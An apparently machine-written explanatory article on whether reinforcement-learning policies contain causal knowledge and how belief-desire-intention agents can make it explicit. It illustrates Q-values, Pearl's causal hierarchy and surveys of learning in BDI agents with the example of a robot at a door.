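# Causal knowledge in reinforcement learning: what learned policies know about cause and effect, and how to make it explicit

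## What are causal models, learned policies and BDI agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A trained agent behaves as if it knew what its actions cause. But it has learned a set of numbers, often the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read a statement such as "pressing the button opens the door" off those weights. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which come from a different tradition, store their beliefs, goals and plans as separate, readable structures, but a person usually has to write most of them. Researchers who study causal knowledge in reinforcement learning want to know how much information about cause and effect a trained agent's numbers contain, and whether that information can be made as readable as a BDI agent's.

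### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent picks an *action* a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a numerical *reward* r. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The definitions are simplest when the agent observes the whole state, but many real agents see only part of it. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that a camera image of a door may fit many different places in a building.

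A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. To rank policies one needs a measure of long-run success, and the usual one is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy offers a helpful reading of the discount: it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these quantities satisfy the Bellman equation, written here in two parts:

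Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. An agent with correct Q-values can act optimally by following the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

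The Bellman equation contains the transition function, which a learning agent does not have at the start. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, describe two ways to proceed. A *model-based* method learns a model of the environment and derives a controller from it. A *model-free* method learns the controller without learning a model. The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects one of them after every step:

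Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size η sets the size of each correction, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The rule contains no transition probabilities. After the environment supplies a next state, the agent adjusts one number and, in the basic version of the method, discards the experience.

Model-free methods themselves differ in what they store. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates value-based methods, where the policy is implicit in a value function, from policy optimisation methods, where the policy is an explicit function with its own adjustable parameters. "Explicit" here means only that the policy exists as a separate object, so a policy network with a million weights counts as explicit even though it is unreadable.

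Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that people apply "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model more narrowly as any approximation of the transition function with a bounded error, which suits questions about causal knowledge better. On this definition, a world model gives the probability of an outcome after an action, while a policy gives the probability of an action in a situation. Whether a world model can be computed from a policy is then a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the policy.

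### A robot at a closed door

We can illustrate the definitions with a robot standing in front of a door that is either closed or open. The robot has two actions, *press* (press a button beside the door) and *go* (try to go through the door). Pressing the button opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and has no effect on an open one. Going through the open door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Trying to go through the door when it is closed changes nothing. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

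The open door is the easy case. Going through earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while pressing only wastes a step, so V(open) = 1. With the door closed, pressing is the only action that can ever lead to a reward, so V(closed) equals Q(closed, press), and the Bellman equation gives

Q(closed, press) = 0.9 × [0.8 × V(open) + 0.2 × V(closed)] = 0.72 + 0.18 × Q(closed, press)

Solving for Q(closed, press) gives 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.878. Walking into the closed door uses up a step without moving the robot, so Q(closed, go) = 0.9 × 0.878 = 0.790. Likewise, Q(open, press) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

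| State | Q-value of *press* | Q-value of *go* |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Door open | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Under the greedy policy, the agent presses when the door is closed and goes when it is open. Walking into a closed door still has a high value, 0.790, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent behaves sensibly from the next step onwards. The only penalty for the mistake is therefore one step of delay.

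Q-learning would settle around the same 0.878 without storing the probability 0.8. Once the other values are right, each press moves Q(closed, press) towards one of two targets. If the door opens, the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it stays closed, the target is 0.9 × 0.878 = 0.790. Four presses in five succeed, so the average target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.790 = 0.878. The Q-value therefore reflects the button's success rate, but combined with the discount and the reward in a single number.

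### Seeing, doing and imagining

Whether such numbers amount to *causal* knowledge depends on what "causal" means. The most widely used account, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts by distinguishing between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value from outside. The second operation is an *intervention*, which Pearl writes as do(X = x).

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented clinic that offers two treatments, 0 and 1. The doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. The youngest 40% of the population would recover under treatment 0. Treatment 1 is somewhat worse. Suppose that only the youngest 30% would recover under it. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 has recovered, because all of them are old, while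 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 have. Treatment 1 therefore looks far better to someone who studies the records without knowing the patients' ages. If the clinic instead assigned treatments regardless of age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. Age is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and its apparent result.

A causal Bayesian network is a way of writing down enough about the clinic to get both sets of figures. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the standard definition. A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles, with one node per variable, and a joint probability distribution that splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents in the graph:

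P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

The network is *causal* if the same factors also yield the result of every intervention. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one deletes the factor for X, holds X at x, and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the clinic, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to recovery and from treatment to recovery, so the joint distribution is P(age) × P(treatment | age) × P(recovery | treatment, age). Conditioning on treatment in the full distribution gives the misleading figures in the records. Deleting P(treatment | age), which describes the doctors' habit, gives 40% and 30%. A graph with its arrows drawn the wrong way could fit the records equally well but give wrong answers for interventions, so the joint distribution alone does not determine the direction of the arrows.

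Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions into three levels by what it takes to answer them. *Association* questions are about what we can infer about other variables from an observation, P(y | x). *Intervention* questions are about what happens if someone acts, P(y | do(x)). Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of whether braking hard now will avoid an accident. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened had things gone differently, for example whether the hard braking prevented the accident.

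Knowing the effects of interventions is not always enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose the door has a second button that also works with probability 0.8, and the robot has just pressed the first one without success. Whether the second would have opened the door depends on why the buttons fail. If they share a power supply that drops out 20% of the time, the second would have failed too. If each button has its own loose contact, the second would have worked with probability 0.8. The robot can't distinguish the two wirings by pressing one button at a time, because both give the same probabilities for every action it can take. Answering the counterfactual question requires a *structural causal model*, which goes beyond a causal Bayesian network by specifying the function that determines each variable and the unobserved background factors, such as the power supply, that feed into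 these functions.

### What a transition function leaves out

In an MDP where the agent chooses its own actions, the transition function belongs to the level of intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues write it as the probability of the next state when the action is set from outside. "The door opens with probability 0.8 if the robot presses" describes what the action causes, and a robot that has the whole transition function can predict the consequences of any sequence of its own actions. It matters that the agent chooses the actions, because probabilities estimated from records of somebody else's decisions may be mere associations, as in the clinic.

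A transition function has a second gap, even when the agent chooses every action. It treats the state as a single object, so it leaves out how the variables within the state may affect one another. Suppose that a lamp hangs above the door, and that whenever the robot presses the button, either the door opens and the lamp lights up within the same time step or neither happens. The opening door might close an electrical contact that switches on the lamp, or the button might light the lamp, causing a light sensor to release the door. The transition function is the same in both cases, with probability 0.8 for "open and lit" and 0.2 for "closed and dark" after a press.

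This illustrates a general point from Richens and colleagues. When a state consists of two variables X and Y, almost every transition function is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X, so the causal direction is not *identifiable*, meaning that the available information does not determine it. An agent can still plan optimally for any goal in that environment, because planning requires only the transition function. The robot gets through the door equally well under either wiring. The wiring matters when something other than the robot's actions interferes. If the bulb burns out, for instance, the door still opens with the electrical contact but no longer opens with the light sensor.

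Richens and colleagues note that a transition function encodes some causal information beyond the effects of actions, but they leave open how much of this information an agent needs to pursue many goals. Their non-identifiability argument applies to variables at the same moment. If the lamp lit up one time step before the door moved, the transition function would show the order of events.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

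The BDI approach began in philosophy. Michael Bratman described people as planning agents whose intentions commit them to a course of action, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave beliefs, goals and intentions a precise logical meaning. Programming languages built on these ideas store all three as data structures. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes *beliefs* as the agent's information about the world and itself, which may be incomplete or wrong; *desires* as the states of the world it aims for, which may conflict; and *intentions* as the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, which must be consistent with one another.

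A BDI agent runs through the same cycle over and over:

1. *Belief revision.* New input from the sensors updates the beliefs, with a check for contradictions. The robot's camera reports a closed door, and the belief "the door is closed" replaces "the door is open".
2. *Option generation.* The agent derives desires from its beliefs and current intentions. A parcel is waiting in the next room, so one option is to be there. Another is to recharge.
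3. *Filtering.* The agent drops options that are unrealistic or that clash with one another, and the remainder become intentions.
4. *Plan execution.* The agent selects a plan for an intention and carries out its steps.

Most BDI systems use a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance instead of generating plans as they run, although some researchers have the agent learn plans or parts of plans from experience. A plan usually has three components. The *trigger* is the event the plan responds to, such as a new goal or a changed belief. The *context condition* specifies when the plan applies. The *body* contains the steps, which may be actions, tests or sub-goals that call on other plans. When an event occurs, the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) collects the plans with a matching trigger, keeps those whose context condition holds under the agent's current beliefs, and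 picks one. If that plan fails, the interpreter can look for another way to reach the same goal.

The robot's know-how about the closed door fits into one such plan:

> **Trigger:** new goal, be in the next room
> **Context condition:** the door is closed
> **Body:** press the button until the door is open; go through the door

Anyone can read this plan, and a programmer who moves the robot to a building with sliding doors and floor pads can adapt it by changing one word. In normal use, it produces the same behaviour as the Q-values do for a closed door. However, the plan omits the success rate of 0.8, so the robot has no basis for comparing the button with a slower but more reliable route. It also does not state that pressing the button opens the door. The programmer knew this, but the plan reflects it only in the order of its steps. A plan can therefore be readable without making causal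 knowledge readable, although the two often go together.

### Containing, using and inspecting causal knowledge

The claim that an agent "has" causal knowledge can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

An agent *contains* a piece of causal knowledge if someone could in principle compute it from the agent's numbers or behaviour. The door's Q-values contain the 0.8, because anyone who knows the reward and the discount can calculate it from them. The greedy policy for this one task does not contain it, since the policy would still press when the door is closed and go when it is open if the button worked only one time in ten. How much causal knowledge an agent contains depends on which part of it one examines and on how varied its tasks are.

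To *use* the knowledge is a stronger property. The knowledge must help produce the agent's actions, so that a change in it would lead to a suitable change in behaviour. Suppose the button wears out and its success rate falls to 0.1. An agent that plans with a stored transition function can correct one entry and recompute the value of the closed door, which drops from 0.878 to 0.474. It can then take a detour worth 0.6 if there is one. A Q-learner has no such entry to correct, so it keeps pressing the button until enough failed presses have lowered its stored value of 0.878. Richens and colleagues prove that the policies of sufficiently capable agents encode a world model, but they say that the proof does not show that the agents use it, for planning or for anything else. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what such an agent "knows". To establish use, researchers have to interfere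 with the agent, for example by altering an internal feature that seems to represent the door and checking whether the actions change to match.

Knowledge is *inspectable*, or explicit, if it is stored in a form that a person or program can read, query and change piece by piece. Agiollo and Omicini make a corresponding distinction between symbolic systems, which manipulate symbols that people can interpret, and subsymbolic ones such as neural networks, which process only numbers. Whether knowledge is inspectable is independent of whether the agent uses it. A robot that plans with a neural network trained to predict the next camera image uses its world model at every step, but its engineers may still be unable to find what the network has learned about a door in its weights. Conversely, a BDI agent may have the readable belief "pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.8" in its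 belief base but no plan that ever consults it, so deleting the belief would not change the agent's behavior.

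## What do surveys say about learning in BDI agents?

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to let BDI agents learn some of their knowledge. According to several surveys, most of this work has been on choosing and generating plans, with more recent work on beliefs. None of the surveys was designed to record whether an agent has learned what its actions cause, but their tables contain enough information for a partial answer.

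### Planners before learning

The oldest of these surveys, *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013), is about planning rather than learning. It reviews systems that combine BDI agents with automated planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions from a description of the available actions. BDI languages had mostly avoided planners because generating a new plan takes a lot of computation. They relied on libraries of ready-made plans, which kept them fast but inflexible. An agent with a planner can construct a new plan when nothing in its library works, or find a way to make an existing plan's context condition true.

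A planner needs something that a plan library can do without, namely a statement of what each action does. In the classical notation, STRIPS, an action has a precondition, a list of facts that it makes true (the add-list) and a list of facts that it makes false (the delete-list). If the precondition holds, then

new state = (old state without the delete-list) ∪ add-list

For the robot at the closed door, *press* would have the precondition "the door is closed", the add-list "the door is open" and the delete-list "the door is closed". A simple forward-search planner tries each action whose preconditions hold, computes the resulting state, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches the goal or runs out of new states. It would find "press, then go" even if no programmer had written that plan.

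Unlike the BDI plan for the same door, the STRIPS description is explicit causal knowledge about an action, because it specifies that pressing the button opens the door. But a person still has to write it, and like the plan, it leaves out the success rate. Meneguzzi and de Silva point out that most BDI interpreters allow for actions that fail but don't explicitly model the probability of each outcome. They knew of only some initial work connecting BDI agents to probabilistic planners.

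In *Agent programming in the cognitive era*, Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020) argued against some authors' claim that developers would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. Several of them had helped to build BDI languages, and they present the paper as a viewpoint rather than an exhaustive survey. They sort earlier work by the phases of the agent's cycle (sense, plan, act). Machine learning takes up a small part of the paper, mainly a handful of systems that learn which of the programmer's plans to select. They also found that research had been piecemeal and that much of it had never reached the production versions of BDI languages.

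The surveys' most useful distinction is between two ways of adding a learned component. In "AI as a service", the agent calls an external component, such as a speech recogniser, and receives its output as a new percept. Alternatively, the component replaces or extends part of the agent's own reasoning, for instance by working out the context conditions of plans. The choice matters for causal knowledge because only an external service's outputs reach the belief base, while whatever it has learned about the environment stays inside the service. A component inside the reasoning cycle can change the readable parts of the agent, but it may not.

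### How the authors chose their material

Two surveys by Erduran focus on machine learning. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Cognitive and Autonomous BDI Agents* (2022) tabulates 22 works, and its extended version, *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents* (2023), tabulates 33. Erduran searched Google Scholar for three keywords, took the first five of 16,400 results, and followed citations from them in both directions. Erduran included only systems with a BDI architecture.

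The most detailed survey is by Agiollo and Omicini, from October 2025. They ran four queries on five search engines and inspected the first five pages of results for each combination. They also searched any surveys they found for further works. They asked six questions about the resulting 98 works: how each system integrates machine learning, which BDI component the learned model replaces, how the system represents beliefs, desires and intentions, what kind of model it uses, how that model learns, and whether runnable code is available.

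| Survey | Main question | Selection and sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and de Silva | How do planners fit into BDI agents? | Comparison of architectures in one common notation |
| Bordini and colleagues | What can agent programming still contribute? | Selective review by phase of the agent's cycle |
| Erduran | How does machine learning fit into BDI agents? | BDI systems only, sorted by type of learning, number of agents and tightness of integration |
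| Agiollo and Omicini | Which BDI component does each learned model serve? | BDI and "BDI-like" systems, sorted by component |

Neither search on machine learning was deep, as a comparison of their results shows. Erduran's 2023 table includes 16 works that use reinforcement learning, all about BDI agents, but only five of them also appear in Agiollo and Omicini's tables. The figure of 98 therefore comes from a sample, probably one that favours recent and popular work.

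A second difficulty is the phrase "BDI-like". Agiollo and Omicini included systems whose designers never mention beliefs or intentions, as long as they could map the design at least partly onto the BDI architecture. For example, many agents built on large language models keep a written record of their surroundings and consult it before acting, and Agiollo and Omicini treat this record as a belief base. The mapping makes very different systems comparable, but the counts then depend partly on how the two of them interpreted each design. A system can also appear in the survey without any of the machinery that makes a BDI agent inspectable, such as context conditions or a consistency check on beliefs.

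### Which parts of the agent learn

The table below compares the totals in Agiollo and Omicini's text with the number of rows in their tables. The last two columns count the works in each module that rely mainly on reinforcement learning or on language models. For planning, these two counts are approximate and also draw on the text. Many systems appear in several modules.

| Module | Works given in text | Rows in table | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
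|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | no total | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Belief revision | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief representation | 46 | 46 | 3 | 30 |
| Desire representation | 6 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Option generation | 0 | no table | 0 | 0 |
| Intention representation | no total | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| Intention filtering | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | 62 | 58 | about 8 | about 40 |
| Action | no total | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 98 systems, 81 deal with belief representation, planning or both. Within belief representation, 14 works keep beliefs implicitly in a model's parameters, 27 use a learned model to update beliefs, and five use one to infer new beliefs. Only seven works are listed under belief revision, and most of them turn sensor data into beliefs without dealing with contradictions between beliefs.

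The figures for desires are the least reliable. The text mentions six works, but the table lists 15, and many of those model *other* agents, which is different from an agent learning its own desires. Jara-Ettinger's approach (2019), for example, infers what someone else wants from their observed behaviour by simulating a reinforcement learner with hypothesised beliefs and desires. In two of the newest systems, both from 2025, people tell the agent its goals in ordinary language.

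Agiollo and Omicini found no work that uses machine learning for option generation, the step that produces an agent's desires. They attribute this to learned models being too unreliable for a step that requires valid, consistent symbols. A language model, for example, might invent options unrelated to the situation. Erduran had already found no learning at the level of goals in 2022, so the gap does not seem to be an accident of one search.

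Intentions appear to be slightly better covered, but most of the 17 entries represent them as vectors inside a network or as free text. The survey argues that nobody can validate an intention that exists only implicitly. Two of the three works on filtering describe a conversational agent and its successor. The third, DECKARD (2023), uses a language model to break a goal into sub-goals, which the survey counts as implicit filtering.

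Planning is by far the largest module. According to the survey's text, it covers 62 works, 51 of which generate plans from scratch. The table lists only 58 works but shows a similar proportion generating plans, roughly 48. The other works select among existing plans or repair failed ones. Repair is rare because it requires finding out why a plan failed, which is in large part a causal question. Most generated plans are in ordinary language, and the survey cites only two works, both from 2025, for plans in a rigorous symbolic format. Plans in ordinary language are easy to read, but a program cannot readily check them, and like the hand-written plan for the door, they may leave the effects of their steps unstated.

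### Reinforcement learning gives way to language models

In Erduran's 2023 table, 16 of the 33 works use reinforcement learning, compared with 12 of 22 in the earlier version. Most of the others use decision trees or neural networks, and none use language models. Two years later, Agiollo and Omicini count 50 works out of 98 that rely on language models in some way. They give no total for reinforcement learning, but their tables and text assign about 13 works to it, one of which (DECKARD) also uses a language model.

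This shift is partly due to the survey's broader inclusion criteria, since most of the language-model agents would not have met Erduran's requirement of a BDI architecture. It also reflects a real change in what researchers build. Of the survey's 98 works, 68 date from after 2020.

Only 25 of the 98 systems that Agiollo and Omicini survey update their learned models while running. These include the adversarially trained BDI agents of Pulawski and colleagues (2021) and the decision trees that Singh and colleagues (2010, 2011) use to estimate whether a plan will succeed. The other 73 train their models only before deployment, and 43 of these rely on a large pretrained model to handle unfamiliar situations without further training. Agiollo and Omicini consider this a mistake, because environments change and even large pretrained models need updating for particular settings. They cite three works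 that explore fine-tuning a large model during the agent's lifetime, although their tables mark one of them, Retroformer, as not learning online.

This difference matters for causal knowledge as well as for adaptability. An agent that learns while it acts can observe the results of its own interventions and use them to correct a false belief about what an action does. A model that stopped learning before deployment can correct such a belief only if the surrounding program records the failure, as some of the language-model agents do in a text memory.

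Public code, however, is more common for systems based on language models. About 60% of them (31 systems) have it, compared with only seven of the other 48. Anyone who wants to examine what a reinforcement-learning BDI agent has learned will therefore often have to rebuild the agent first.

### Causal learning in one system, or two

Agiollo and Omicini label the learning method of only one work as causal. In that work, Ho and colleagues (2022) use causal learning to build an agent's model of other minds and to generate plans, so the survey lists it under both beliefs and planning. The survey lists the format of the beliefs as undefined and records neither online learning nor code. Pereira and colleagues (2019) could also count as causal because they combine deep networks with causal reasoning to approximate constraints in a control problem, but the survey classes their method as a neural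 network. Erduran's table lists no causal method for any of its 33 works.

The count of one or two in 98 covers only systems whose designers set out to learn causes. The number of systems that contain causal knowledge may be quite different. For instance, seven of the surveyed works use Bayesian networks, but the survey does not record whether any of these networks is causal. Two of the planning systems have a world model of some kind. Hao and colleagues (2023) use theirs to simulate the outcome of a plan, and DECKARD's language model proposes an abstract one that reinforcement learning then checks. The values that the reinforcement learners store also depend on what their actions cause.

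The survey makes none of these distinctions because causal content is not one of its categories. The four search queries do not contain the word "causal", and the six research questions cover the format of a belief (vector, text, graph) but not whether it describes a state of the world or the effect of an action. This is reasonable for a survey of architectures, but it means the literature on learning BDI agents has no inventory of where these agents store causal knowledge.

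The omission is more striking because Agiollo and Omicini recommend future research on using learned models to rule out desires the agent cannot achieve, check whether an intention would break a norm, and abandon goals that have become unachievable because the environment changed. For each task, they propose predicting how the environment will evolve. An agent would need a world model if its predictions also had to account for its own actions.

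### The charge of eliminativism

Agiollo and Omicini also criticize the field more broadly for what they, following Ricci and colleagues, call *eliminativism*. In the philosophy of mind, this is the view that beliefs and desires do not really exist. In engineering, it means that once a learned component performs well, designers treat concepts such as belief, goal and intention as unnecessary and stop building agents around them. They accept that this may be a quicker route to some form of intelligence and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. But they argue that it generally undermines the engineering of intelligent systems, because designers need high-level concepts to structure a system properly.

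Bordini and colleagues give more specific reasons for keeping the concepts. An agent with explicit goals and intentions can explain why it is doing something and why it chose one way of doing it over another. Its decision-making is also easier to verify formally, whereas a learned policy is often opaque and comes without guarantees of correctness. These advantages matter in medicine or disaster response, where people have to rely on the agent and may need to correct it.

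There are good arguments for end-to-end learning, and its critics make some of them. Agiollo and Omicini describe agents built on learned models as performing remarkably well in experiments. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that programming agents by hand requires the programmer to anticipate every contingency and often produces brittle systems. There is little evidence that BDI structure makes up for this. Bordini and colleagues cite a finding that BDI languages allow faster development with fewer errors, but it compares them with mainstream programming languages, not with trained agents. Neither group reports an experiment that compares a BDI agent with an end-to-end learner on the same tasks, measuring how well each performs and how easily people can correct it.

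Mapping generic agents onto BDI also weakens the charge. If a language-model agent counts as having beliefs because it keeps notes, leaving the word "belief" out of its design eliminates very little, and adding the word would not make its plans easier to verify. In practice, it matters whether people can inspect the agent's knowledge and whether the agent uses it. A designer can use BDI vocabulary throughout and still fail to provide this. A network trained end to end may also contain something resembling a belief, depending on what it has learned.

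The two sides are closer than the word "eliminativism" suggests. Bordini and colleagues propose agents in which programmers write the plans for some goals, especially where safety or regulation prescribes a procedure, while the agent learns or computes how to achieve others. This division seems sensible, but it does not by itself make the learned part readable. If the robot learns how to get through doors and a programmer writes only the rule that it must never block a fire exit, people can inspect the rule, but the robot's knowledge of what the button does may still be hard to read from its learned parameters.

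## What happens to a BDI agent's causal knowledge when plans are learned?

A programmer who writes a plan for a BDI agent is making a causal claim. The plan for the closed door amounts to the claim that if the door is closed, and the robot presses the button until it opens and then goes through, the robot will end up in the next room. This belongs to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, because it concerns what happens when the agent carries out the steps. With C for the context condition, B for the body and G for the goal in the trigger, we can write it as

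P(G | C, do(B)) is high

The programmer leaves out how high the probability is, and also why B leads to G.

In practice, programmers often make context conditions stricter than necessary so that the agent selects the plan they prefer, as Padgham and Singh point out in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*. Suppose the robot can also reach the next room by a detour, and the programmer gives the detour the context condition "the button is broken". The detour works equally well when the button is fine, but the programmer wanted the robot to try the button first. Anyone who reads the condition as a causal claim will wrongly conclude that the detour works only when the button is broken. Padgham and Singh object that the agent loses a backup plan, for instance when the button works but a trolley is blocking it. They would rather let programmers state their preferences separately.

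### Learning when a plan works

The most cautious way to add learning is to keep the programmer's steps and learn only the context conditions. Airiau, Padgham and colleagues note in *Enhancing the Adaptation of BDI Agents Using Learning Techniques* that a BDI agent can switch to another plan after a failure but cannot learn to choose better next time, because both the plans and their contexts are hard-coded. In their approach, the programmer's condition is only a first guess, which the agent refines from experience. Where actions can fail by chance, the agent uses decision trees, each a learned series of questions about the situation that ends in an estimate of how likely the plan is to succeed.

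Suppose the robot has a plan to press the button once and then go, and has tried it 200 times on a closed door. A small light on the button's panel was on in 150 attempts, of which 120 succeeded. All 50 attempts with the light off failed. A tree learner would split the attempts by whether the light was on, and the programmer could read the result as a new context condition, "the panel light is on", with a success rate of 80%. This causal claim is more complete than the hand-written one, which had no success rate.

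Plans that call on sub-goals make it harder to learn from failures. If the robot fails to deliver a parcel, the delivery plan may have been wrong for the situation, or the agent may have picked a bad plan for getting through a door along the way. Attributing a mistake at the door to the delivery plan would give that plan a false context condition. Airiau, Padgham and colleagues tested three learning mechanisms in *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*, using 17 plans, a hierarchy of goals and plans four levels deep, and world states described by six yes/no attributes. All context conditions started out as "true", so the agent had to learn every restriction itself. One mechanism learned all the decision trees at once from all the data. A second worked from the bottom up, so that each tree waited until the trees below it had formed, which reduces the risk of attributing a failure to the wrong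 plan but takes longer. In this test, both needed 100 recorded attempts before they used a tree. The third used its trees after five to ten attempts and chose plans at random, with a higher probability for those with higher estimated success rates.

An agent's learned knowledge can also go out of date, for example when a button wears out. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues address this with a confidence measure that determines how much the agent relies on its learning at any moment. This lets the agent relearn any number of times. They demonstrated the method on an energy management controller.

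Decision trees stay readable, and a programmer can overrule a single branch. However, a tree only records the circumstances in which a plan succeeded, which may not be why it succeeded. If the panel light and the button share a power supply, the light is only a sign that the button will work. Once the bulb burns out, the tree predicts failure and the robot stops using a plan that still works.

### The Cape Town comparison

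In *Autonomous self-learning agents in 3D virtual worlds*, a University of Cape Town project, Dollie compared a BDI agent that used rewards to adjust its context conditions with one that did not. Each agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to kill all six predators without dying. It can explore, attack, eat or flee. A survival goal blocks attacking and exploring when the agent's health is too low or the danger too high.

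The programmer fixes these limits in the ordinary BDI agent. In the learning version, they are two thresholds, one for health and one for danger, that change with experience. The agent receives +1 for every two predators it kills, another +1 for killing all six, and −1 for dying. After successes it tolerates lower health and more danger before retreating, and after deaths it becomes more cautious.

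Dollie ran both agents through three simulations of 20 rounds each, along with one agent based on an MDP and another based on a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. The score combines success, speed, kills, and how often attacks and escapes worked.

| Agent | Predators killed (of 6) | Survival time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI with learning | 5.4 | 236 | 1.64 |
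| BDI without learning | 5.2 | 324 | 1.52 |
| POMDP | 5.0 | 300 | 1.19 |
| MDP | 2.3 | 178 | 0.77 |

Adding learning to the BDI agent brought no observable improvement. The p-values for the difference between the two BDI agents were 0.85 for kills, 0.10 for survival time and 0.53 for the score. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance could explain the small differences in the table. The learning agent scored significantly better than the POMDP and MDP agents, but this advantage probably comes from the hand-written goals and plans, since the two BDI agents performed alike.

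This is weak evidence against learning in general. The ordinary BDI agent already killed 87% of the predators, which left little room for improvement. Dollie also suspects that the learning rate was too high, because the agent grew reckless after a few wins, lost several rounds, and then became overcautious. The data may also contain an error, because the survival times printed for the second and third simulations are identical in all ten rounds listed, although the kill counts differ.

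The agent could not have learned much about causes in any case, because each death shifts the same two thresholds, whichever plan led to it. Anyone can read the thresholds, but they represent how much risk the agent accepts and contain nothing specific about the effects of attacking or fleeing.

### Learning which plan to choose

An agent can learn a Q-value for each plan in each situation, instead of a condition for each plan, and pick the plan with the highest Q-value. Bosello and Ricci, in *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents*, make this possible in Jason, an interpreter for the BDI language AgentSpeak. When the learner has to choose, the interpreter collects the plans that the programmer has marked as options for the current goal, removes those whose context condition does not hold, and passes the rest to a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm treats each plan as a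 single action, whether it consists of one movement or a long procedure.

The prototype uses SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes there.

An engineer can still read the steps of every plan, but not the reasons for the ranking. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the door example, two very different plans both have a value of about 0.73. One is to press a button that works 30% of the time until the door opens, and then go through. The other is to walk down a corridor that never fails but brings the reward only on the fourth step (0.9³ = 0.729). The engineer cannot tell from the value whether the button needs repair. A decision tree would at least have kept the success rate separate from the delay.

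### Learning the steps themselves

Bosello and Ricci mainly aim to let the agent learn the bodies of some plans. They call the programmer's plans "hard" and the learned ones "soft". For a soft plan, the programmer specifies the goal, the beliefs the learner may consider, the actions it may take, and rules for the reward and for when an episode ends.

They tested the idea on grids of about 5 × 5 cells, where the agent starts in a random cell and has to reach a fixed target. The learner observes only the agent's position and can move in four directions. The reward is 10 at the target and −1 elsewhere. At each step, the interpreter computes the reward from the agent's beliefs, and SARSA updates its Q-values and picks a move. The interpreter then adds this move to the current intention, followed by another request to the learner. A soft plan therefore runs like any other intention, and hard and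 soft plans can call one another.

The agent learned a policy in about 1,000 episodes and came close to the shortest routes after about 5,000, once it was taking fewer than 5% of its actions at random. Bosello and Ricci stress that they used this test only to check that the framework runs, and that the results don't show how it would perform on larger problems.

A soft plan keeps its goal, and its reward rule is a readable definition of success. But its steps now exist only as Q-values, and its context condition can become a number too. The agent can check the plan's expected return in the current situation and fall back on another plan if the return is below a cut-off. This check is useful but does not identify which features of the situation make the plan work. The cut-off also depends on the rewards. If the programmer raises the reward at the target from 10 to 100, every expected return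 changes and the cut-off has to change too, even though each move has the same effect as before.

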